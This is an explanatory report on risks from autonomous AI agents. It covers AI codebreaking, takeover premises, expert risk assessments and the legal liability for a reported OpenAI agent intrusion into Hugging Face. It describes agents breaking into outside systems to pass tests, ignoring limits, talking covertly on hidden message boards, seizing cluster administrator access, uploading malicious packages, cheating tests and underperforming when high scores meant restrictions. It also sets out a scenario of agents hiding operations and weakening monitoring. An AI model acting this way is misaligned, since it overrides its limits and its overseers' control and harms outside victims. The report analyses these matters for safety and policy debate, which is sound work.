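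Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the discovery is, because the companies are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), US agencies had said earlier that week that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and British officials agreed, but Bitcoin's price still plunged.

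The NSA's advice for government networks was more urgent. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography. The agency adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Switching encryption methods protects new messages but not data that adversaries have already copied.

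The worst case would be for the replacements to fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method, though no system in use was affected. In late November, the company announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered it impractical. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its cryptographic methods and can test the new ones as it goes. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends.

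Nothing so far suggests this is about to happen. The discoveries came from controlled tests, and nobody has reported an attack that uses them. But they show that two companies' models could find faults in something almost every network relies on. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being able to switch encryption methods quickly matters more than confidence in any one of them.

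### Agents that gather money, computers and influence

In the slowest route to catastrophe, which requires no single large attack, uncontrolled agents would start by paying for copies of themselves, as in METR's rogue replication model. They would then gain influence over people until removing them became impossible or impractical.

Small versions of the early steps have happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials and stored files in a stranger's account, though they did so to pass a test and apparently not to gain wealth. Scribner reports that banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. Customers or criminals may have set these up, so they are weak evidence that agents acquire money for themselves. Agents have copied themselves from machine to machine only in tests.

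Cost is a serious obstacle to an agent copying itself on a large scale. Renting a machine for each copy of a small model costs $24–48 a day, so a million copies would cost roughly $9–18 billion a year. Ransomware victims paid criminals a little over $1 billion in 2023, according to the research company Chainalysis. Even all of that money would pay for only about 60,000 to 125,000 copies for a year. An agent could avoid rent by stealing machines, and legitimate work might pay better than crime, but a large business needs banks and suppliers that can lead investigators to it.

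Influence is harder to measure. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attacker who told AI tools to break into nine Mexican government agencies and left the tools to work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records. An agent with such records could impersonate or blackmail people, but no agent is known to have built up influence this way for its own ends.

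It is also unknown whether such a population could survive a determined effort to remove it. Dubber and Lazar imagine a rogue military agent that stays scattered and mostly inactive, and they think removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Humans could also lose influence slowly, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. This would not require an intrusion, so better cybersecurity would do little to prevent it.

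### Would the survivors rebuild?

In the worst case, an infrastructure attack would cut off power on every continent for months. Billions of people depend on pumped water, refrigerated food and working transport, and a large share of them might die. The catastrophe would be unprecedented in scale, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would end humanity.

A cyberattack mainly destroys data and machines. It would leave farmland, tools, printed books and most people's skills intact, and hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity. Even if 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people died, 82 million would remain, many times the number alive when farming began. On a much smaller scale, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days after the NotPetya attack, while its staff kept much of its cargo moving by hand.

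A hostile agent would need electricity to keep attacking power stations as survivors restored them. A blackout complete enough to prevent all rebuilding would also switch off the machines the agent runs on, unless it controlled a protected power supply.

The argument gives less reason to expect a full recovery. Maersk could buy new computers from factories that were still working, but no industrial society has ever had to restart when the power was out everywhere. A world that never regained its former freedom or prosperity might count as an existential loss even if humanity survived. Disruption alone is unlikely to cause extinction, but it could contribute to a worse chain of events, such as a collapse that sets off a nuclear war.

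### From computer networks to wider power

The more worrying argument treats cyberspace as a means to something else. Networked computers control money, factories and weapons, and they are how many people receive their instructions. An agent that controlled enough of them might get hold of the power to kill everyone, or to govern everyone permanently. For this to happen through agents acting on their own, at least four further things would have to be true:

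1. The agents pursue an aim that conflicts with human survival or human control, and keep pursuing it for a long time.
2. They can turn access to computers into physical power through weapons, factories or people.
3. They can keep power stations, data centres and chip factories running without the cooperation of people who might refuse.
4. Governments and companies fail to stop them in time.

There is little direct evidence that agents have a lasting aim. In the 2026 incidents, agents ignored limits to finish a task, and nothing suggested a larger plan. The usual reply is that a very capable system wouldn't need to be hostile, because it could destroy people while pursuing a goal that took no account of them. Dubber and Lazar object that such accounts show that a disaster is conceivable, but not how a bad goal would lead to large-scale damage.

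Biological weapons are the most discussed way to do that damage. Lee cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working weapon still takes specialised expertise and physical laboratory work. An agent would have to hire or deceive people with the right skills, or control a laboratory that could do the work without them. People have also used AI to develop conventional weapons. Anthropic found that developers in Russia had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and had loaded the software onto real hardware for simulations. But the developers chose to do this, rather than Claude, and people still have to build, charge and arm such drones.

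An agent that needs computers also needs the economy that supplies them, including factories and power stations. The first route to catastrophe, wrecking infrastructure, would therefore make lasting control harder. No factory that makes advanced chips can yet run without human workers, so the agent would have to keep people working, by paying, persuading or threatening them, until machines could replace them. People could resist by refusing to work, but only if they realised what they were working for and could agree to stop.

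Catastrophe through deliberate misuse requires fewer assumptions than catastrophe caused by a power-seeking agent. A person who wants mass deaths supplies the motive, and an agent that helps with a single devastating weapon does not need to run the economy afterwards. Work on limiting dangerous weapons may therefore reduce existential risk even if no agent ever seeks power for itself.

If someone gives each of the four premises for a takeover a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is about 66%. At 50% each it is about 6%, and at 10% each it is 0.01%. Disagreements about each premise therefore lead to much larger disagreements about the result. Progress in AI could also raise several of these chances at once. If machines came to run laboratories, factories and power stations without human workers, the second and third premises would be much easier to meet,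 and most of the remaining doubt would be about what goals the agents pursued and whether anyone could stop them.

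## How do scientists judge the risk, and why do they disagree?

Most researchers who study AI agents accept that the best ones are skilled hackers and sometimes ignore their instructions. They disagree about whether this could lead to agents that nobody can stop. In 2026 four large groups of experts published assessments of the risk, and all four relied mainly on evidence from before the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

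### How good the evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest of the four. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts worked on the second edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published that edition in February, using evidence from before December 2025. They wrote that humans would lose control only if agents were able to undermine it, tended to use that ability, and were deployed in a way that gave them the opportunity. They judged that current systems lacked the ability. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not get past an unexpected obstacle, so long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible".

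That judgement was soon out of date. In late 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week, although the two figures are probably based on different success rates. OpenAI's agents also spent days in July getting past obstacles that nobody had expected them to overcome. The finding on persistence is less dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had shown this ability only in certain laboratory settings. The agents that have since copied themselves from machine to machine also did so in a laboratory, with nobody trying to remove them.

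In an October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of experiments in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and self-preservation. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote and called a result "speculative" if the study failed on any one of these criteria.

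Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. The evidence for deception was the broadest. The two studies of self-replication had conflicting results, and no study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Dramatic findings attract more attention, so the 19 studies probably include too many of them, yet even this selection didn't support a stronger rating. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce AI risk, and a more alarming result would have suited the institute better.

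The two assessments conflict on situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rated the property "weakly implausible", though scoring the studies generously could change that to "weakly plausible", and scoring them strictly changes it to "highly implausible". One reason for their original rating was that a model may have memorised facts about itself without being able to reason from them. That distinction may not matter much for safety, since a model that has only learned what tests look like can still behave better during one.

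The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and it left open whether reward hacking would appear under natural conditions. The July agents have since provided a clear case in a test that nobody designed to provoke cheating.

The *Singapore Consensus* sets priorities for research and does not estimate how likely a disaster is. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, after a meeting in May. Its contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. This is stronger than the language in the safety report five months earlier. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which critics of the developers had been saying.

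They also worried that people may struggle to check the AI that developers now use to oversee other AI. METR's three investigators faced this problem within weeks, when they had to rely on one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to analyse the attack. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

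### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge likelihoods for 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read one another's, and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to civilisation as a whole, such as a global collapse of democracy.

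Two of the 24 categories cover most of what agents might do in cyberspace. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" means systems that can deceive, hack or spread themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took new precautions. Both categories stayed above 10% even with pragmatic precautions. None of the 24 risks, including AI systems pursuing unintended goals, fell below 5%.

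These figures are hard to take at face value. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The categories overlap, so the combined chance implied by the figures is lower. People also tend to overstate small risks when they rate many of them one at a time. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

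NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, so an attack ten times as costly would come close to the study's loss threshold for a catastrophe even if nobody died. The study puts cyberattacks in the same category as biological and nuclear weapons, so its results can't show how much of the danger comes from cyberattacks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the results.

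More discussion might not produce agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while generalists with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and barely changed each other's minds.

### Researchers who expect worse

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, took a more pessimistic view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). He and his co-authors argued that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" that has the intelligence without the goals. One part would produce theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The theories and answers would both come with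 estimates of uncertainty.

Such a system could help human scientists and act as a guard on ordinary agents. Before an agent used a stranger's credentials, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. The guard would only be as good as its estimates. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a harness carry out the answers. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, so he has a stake in its success.

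David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, has studied how agents learn the wrong goals. In a 2022 experiment, he and his colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went skilfully to the old location. It had learned a goal nobody intended, and nobody could have discovered this from its training record.

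*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger also co-wrote with Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose influence as companies and states come to need them less. Krueger has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI.

Ajeya Cotra bases her view on her investigation of the Hugging Face attack for METR. She wrote in late August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her account of the remaining steps. Agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, then draw newer and more capable models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control how it built its next models. By then governments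 and armies might depend on those models. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

The first step has some support, since OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between July 13 and 19, a period METR's investigation did not cover. But "50% of the way" is an intuitive estimate. Nobody knows how long the path is, and the later steps may be much harder than the early ones. Cotra's scenario also requires agents to hide from people for months or years, and the July agents put little effort into hiding. METR could gain influence if companies have to admit outside evaluators, although it took no payment for the investigation.

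Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most specific forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he worried a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might, within 6–12 months, be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that the industry slow down. His forecast is about what a swarm could do, so a year without such an attack would not by itself prove him wrong. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, and rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

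Amodei has an obvious interest in a slowdown, which could preserve Anthropic's lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Platformer reports that investors had dismissed talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the winners to capture regulation. However, a company about to sell shares gains little by suggesting that products like its own might soon wreck the internet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down, but a slowdown might protect OpenAI's position too. None of this settles whether the forecast is right. A bigger weakness is that Amodei gave few details of how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet.

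### Researchers who see a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations took a long time to adopt them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so an agent that misbehaves should fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with a power station. They also argue that safety can't come from the model alone, because a model often has no information about how its output will be used, and that it requires ordinary measures around the model, such as limited access, monitoring and audits. They note that automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have tended to help defenders more than attackers, and they expect AI to do the same.

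In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide clarifying that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published an article with several people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The two sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a very strong general AI, if someone built and deployed it soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the safety report and Kapoor was one of its writers, though the report does not necessarily represent their views either. Both have built a public reputation on scepticism about AI, so they too would lose something if they were wrong.

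Minor failures came before the July intrusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but OpenAI staff saw those failures in May and the tests continued. Slow adoption also offered no protection, because the developer itself was running the agents, with its newest model. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning works better for hospitals and power companies than for the laboratories where new agents first run.

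Many security specialists blame the developers. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that no security engineer would have accepted such lax sandboxes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls the attack negligence, even though he sits on an OpenAI advisory council.

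*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects objections to Amodei's forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thinks a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but an AI swarm needs either a commercial model, which its developer can cut off, or computing power that somebody has to pay for.

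The objection about cost is weaker than it looks, since a swarm wouldn't need to run a model on every machine it controlled. A thousand agents could direct simple malicious software on millions of computers. At the rental prices for a small open model, the swarm would cost $24,000–48,000 a day, which a successful criminal group could afford. But the swarm would also be easier to stop, because defenders would only have to find the machines running the agents.

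Some specialists side with Amodei. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. That would be a disaster, though a much smaller one than losing the internet. Most of these specialists work for security companies, so the doubters among them are playing down a threat that would bring them customers.

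### Do test results carry over to defended systems?

Much of the dispute is about whether agents would do as well outside a test. Doubters can point to AISI's hardest network, which had no defenders, and to the review's finding that no study scored highly on real-world relevance. Better experiments may not settle the dispute. Uuk and colleagues note that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly, since it could mean releasing an agent to see whether anyone could catch it. The lack of such a test is therefore poor evidence that agents would fail.

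Tests can also make agents look weaker than they are. In some experiments that the safety report describes, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

The most realistic evidence so far came by accident, when agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with a working security team. They got deep into its systems within hours, but the company locked them out about two days later. This is only one case, but it suggests that the ability to break in carries over to real companies better than the ability to stay in.

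### Do agents have lasting aims?

Cotra's scenario requires agents that pursue a goal for much longer than one task. An old theoretical argument holds that agents will seek resources and try to keep running because both help with almost any task, but the review found only narrow experimental evidence of self-preservation.

The July agents were only trying to pass a test, but some of them risked failing their own tasks to help others, and Cotra notes that the larger cheating projects outlasted the agents that began them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this in his newsletter as a culture of cooperation that lets agents change their own goals. Misra's simpler explanation is that training had rewarded the agents for communicating. OpenAI's own account is closer to Misra's.

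How easily the habit returns may matter more than where it came from. Agents set up a new message board the day after OpenAI restarted its tests on a clean server. No agent had to remember the plan, because new agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks came up with it again. This tendency is weaker than the lasting aim Cotra fears, but deleting one group of agents would not remove it.

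### Can defence keep pace?

The safety report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. In July, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *Singapore Consensus* that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. If a small team can fix 20 a month and reports rise from 10 a month to 110, its backlog grows by 90 a month unless AI also speeds up the repairs.

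Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that defenders will benefit has held so far, but only narrowly. Defenders largely averted mass hacks through the PHP flaws in October, although attackers had started before the fixes came out. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within months. A rural hospital with one technician probably can't do that, though large technology companies probably can. Average defences may therefore be a poor guide to defences in the places where an attack would do most harm.

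### Do incidents predict worse ones?

Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone to prevent another intrusion like the one in July is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will keep looking for gaps and will be much more capable in six months. She proposes enforced common standards, and training that no longer leaves models motivated to cheat.

Later discoveries make it hard to treat July as a freak event. Franzen reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, under more than 3,700 names. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Other companies' models misbehave too. In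 a UK AI Security Institute study cited by Platformer, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

These findings show that the problem was widespread before July, but not that it will get worse. The wiki posts and the RubyGems uploads came before OpenAI changed its training and monitoring, so they can't show whether the changes work. OpenAI's experiments with product-style instructions and software suggest that engineering can help a great deal. If more capable models caused fewer incidents over the next year, that would be good evidence for the sceptics, provided developers were looking carefully for incidents.

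## Who is legally responsible when an agent breaks into a system?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable. The law treats an agent that does the same thing very differently, "at least for now", the law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in an article quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Employers are normally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, under a rule called *respondeat superior*, but the rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an agent can't commit one because current law gives it no legal duty to breach.

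The legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour regards the model as the company's tool, which avoids this problem. American agency law already tends to support this view. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of that law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. But treating the agent as a tool only establishes whose act the break-in was. Hacking crimes also depend on what the person using the tool intended, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

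### Criminal law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. OpenAI's agents took information from Hugging Face without authorisation, so a prosecution would depend on whether the access was intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a Justice Department rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until July 20, a week after it ended.

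One agent wrote that it had permission to attack only the target server, which would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written it. But a program can't be a defendant, and according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

The law is clearest when a person tells an agent to hack a victim. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts that courts will treat the agent like any other hacking tool. That would cover most of the spies and criminals who have used agents so far. If the instructions were vague, a court might ask whether a break-in was a foreseeable result. A conviction would be hardest if neither the developer nor the operator could have expected what the agent did. The Hugging Face case is hard to place among these situations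 because OpenAI told its agents to break into computers, but only practice targets.

Lawyers disagree about whether a charge would succeed. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues instead that OpenAI's announcement seems to contain every element of the crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". His comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but it also assumes the human intent that prosecutors lack.

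Cohen and colleagues suggest using a part of the Act that punishes reckless damage. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless. But this part applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so careless containment would not be a crime by itself.

### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is from 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. He wanted to show how weak computer security was, and he meant the worm to spread without disrupting anything. But it copied itself faster than he expected, and it crashed or slowed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres across the United States. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it. A jury convicted Morris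 under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended any harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York ruled that this did not matter. Under the version of the Act then in force, the government had to prove that Morris intended to access computers without authorisation, but not that he intended to stop others from using them or to cause a loss.

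Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the worm, like an agent, spread without further direction from its creator. But Morris designed his program to enter machines he had no right to use, and OpenAI's staff did not design theirs to do so, so the decision would help a prosecutor much less against them. It would be more useful against a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to break into one company and causes far more damage than planned, since the criminal could not avoid liability by saying the damage was an accident.

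### Would earlier warnings change the case?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. After several incidents, he argues, a company that lets another happen acts knowingly. But the Justice Department's rule seems to require the company to know that its agents are attacking a particular victim at the time, not just that agents sometimes attack outsiders.

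Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the company says its leaders did not understand them. This looks more like a failure to follow up than deliberate avoidance, though internal messages disclosed in court could change that assessment.

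Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP, in the report eNCA carried, that a company would have to be at least reckless. He described this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Running many agents could make recklessness easier to prove. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking an outsider, independently of the others, and a company runs 50,000 of them, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will attack. A company that had calculated this figure could hardly claim it thought an attack was unlikely.

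Older cases suggest that juries and prosecutors want evidence of specific, ignored warnings. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts three. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. After a company's self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and in about 30 earlier incidents the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or had been out of control.

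None of these defendants faced a hacking charge, and crimes such as manslaughter do not require proof that anyone meant to access a computer. So ignored warnings would probably matter most in a criminal case where an agent's break-in killed someone, for example by shutting down a hospital.

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting developers over the 2026 incidents. In June a presidential order directed the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But in September FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that by mid-October prosecutors had brought no charges over the Hugging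 Face intrusion, and two senators had proposed extending the CFAA to companies that operate agents.

British prosecutors would face much the same problem as American ones. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should also be a crime. Two other offences in the Act, impairing computers and causing serious damage, can be committed recklessly, but both still require the person to have known that the act was unauthorised.

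### Negligence

A civil claim is easier to prove. The claimant only has to show that its case is more likely true than not, and negligence requires no intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused foreseeable damage that the law compensates.

Duty of care is probably not the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove. People who create a risk of physical harm generally owe reasonable care to anyone it might hurt, including strangers. A court could extend this duty to a company that trains agents to hack, although courts are more cautious when the only losses are financial.

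To decide whether a defendant breached its duty, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose OpenAI could have prevented a break-in by pausing its tests for repairs, at a cost of $200,000, and a break-in would cost outsiders $10 million. At a probability of 1%, the expected harm is $100,000 and OpenAI could reasonably carry on. At 5% it is $500,000, so carrying on would be negligent.

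Repeated incidents matter because they raise the probability of harm that a reasonable company would assume. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites some warning from before July in the ExploitGym paper, which had OpenAI co-authors and appeared two months before the attack. In that paper, GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the secret strings, but 90 did not count because it had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. Using the wrong flaw in a practice target is very different from attacking a stranger, so OpenAI could argue that the paper did not make the July attack foreseeable. The next developer will find that argument much harder to make, since four companies have now had agents enter real organisations' systems.

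To show causation, Hugging Face would argue that the agents could not have reached it if OpenAI had contained them properly. OpenAI might reply that the real cause was the agents' own decisions or weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. A California law bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim shared the blame. A claimant also doesn't have to explain what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies deploying a model may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm.

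The type of damage may be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. American courts often refuse compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage. Hugging Face's losses seem to be mostly of this kind, such as the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing credentials. A patient hurt because an agent shut down a hospital's computers would have a much stronger claim.

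The CFAA lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion. But they have to prove a violation, which again raises the problem of intent, and the Act excludes claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face has so far chosen not to sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. At the time, OpenAI had agreed to neither.

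### Liability without carelessness

Product liability lets people claim for harm from a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. It is a poor fit for the July intrusion because OpenAI never sold the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. It would fit better if a charity bought an agent to fix its website and the agent attacked someone else's website. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

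The European Union has settled that question by treating software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, defective AI systems that go on the market after December 9, 2026 can trigger strict liability, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

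Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that an AI developer might be like a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. That is an argument about negligence, but American tort law generally makes the keeper of a wild animal liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Treating AI developers the same way would mean strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution.

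*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting with explosives. Courts usually reserve this category for uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. Agents are now in common use, and their break-ins have not injured anyone. OpenAI's experiments with better instructions and software also suggest that reasonable care can greatly reduce the risk. A court could more easily apply the category to tests of new hacking agents than to AI in general.

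In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil makes a broader case for strict liability. He argues that training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for third parties that the companies do not pay for, and that some possible disasters are so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. He proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 million. If the company had to pay an extra $100 million after each smaller accident, its expected payment would also be $1 million.

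This makes sense economically, but it requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If that chance were one in ten million, the extra payment should be $10 million. Expert estimates of the danger differ by about this much, so awards could be close to arbitrary.

Strict liability gives a company a stronger reason than negligence does to investigate its agents. Under a negligence rule, its findings can be used as evidence that it knew about a danger, which may discourage it from looking. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew, so it benefits from finding the problem early. Critics such as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier worry that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers, and that AI is too new for existing tort law. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state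 rules would remove the accountability now developing and put nothing in its place.

### The lawsuits so far

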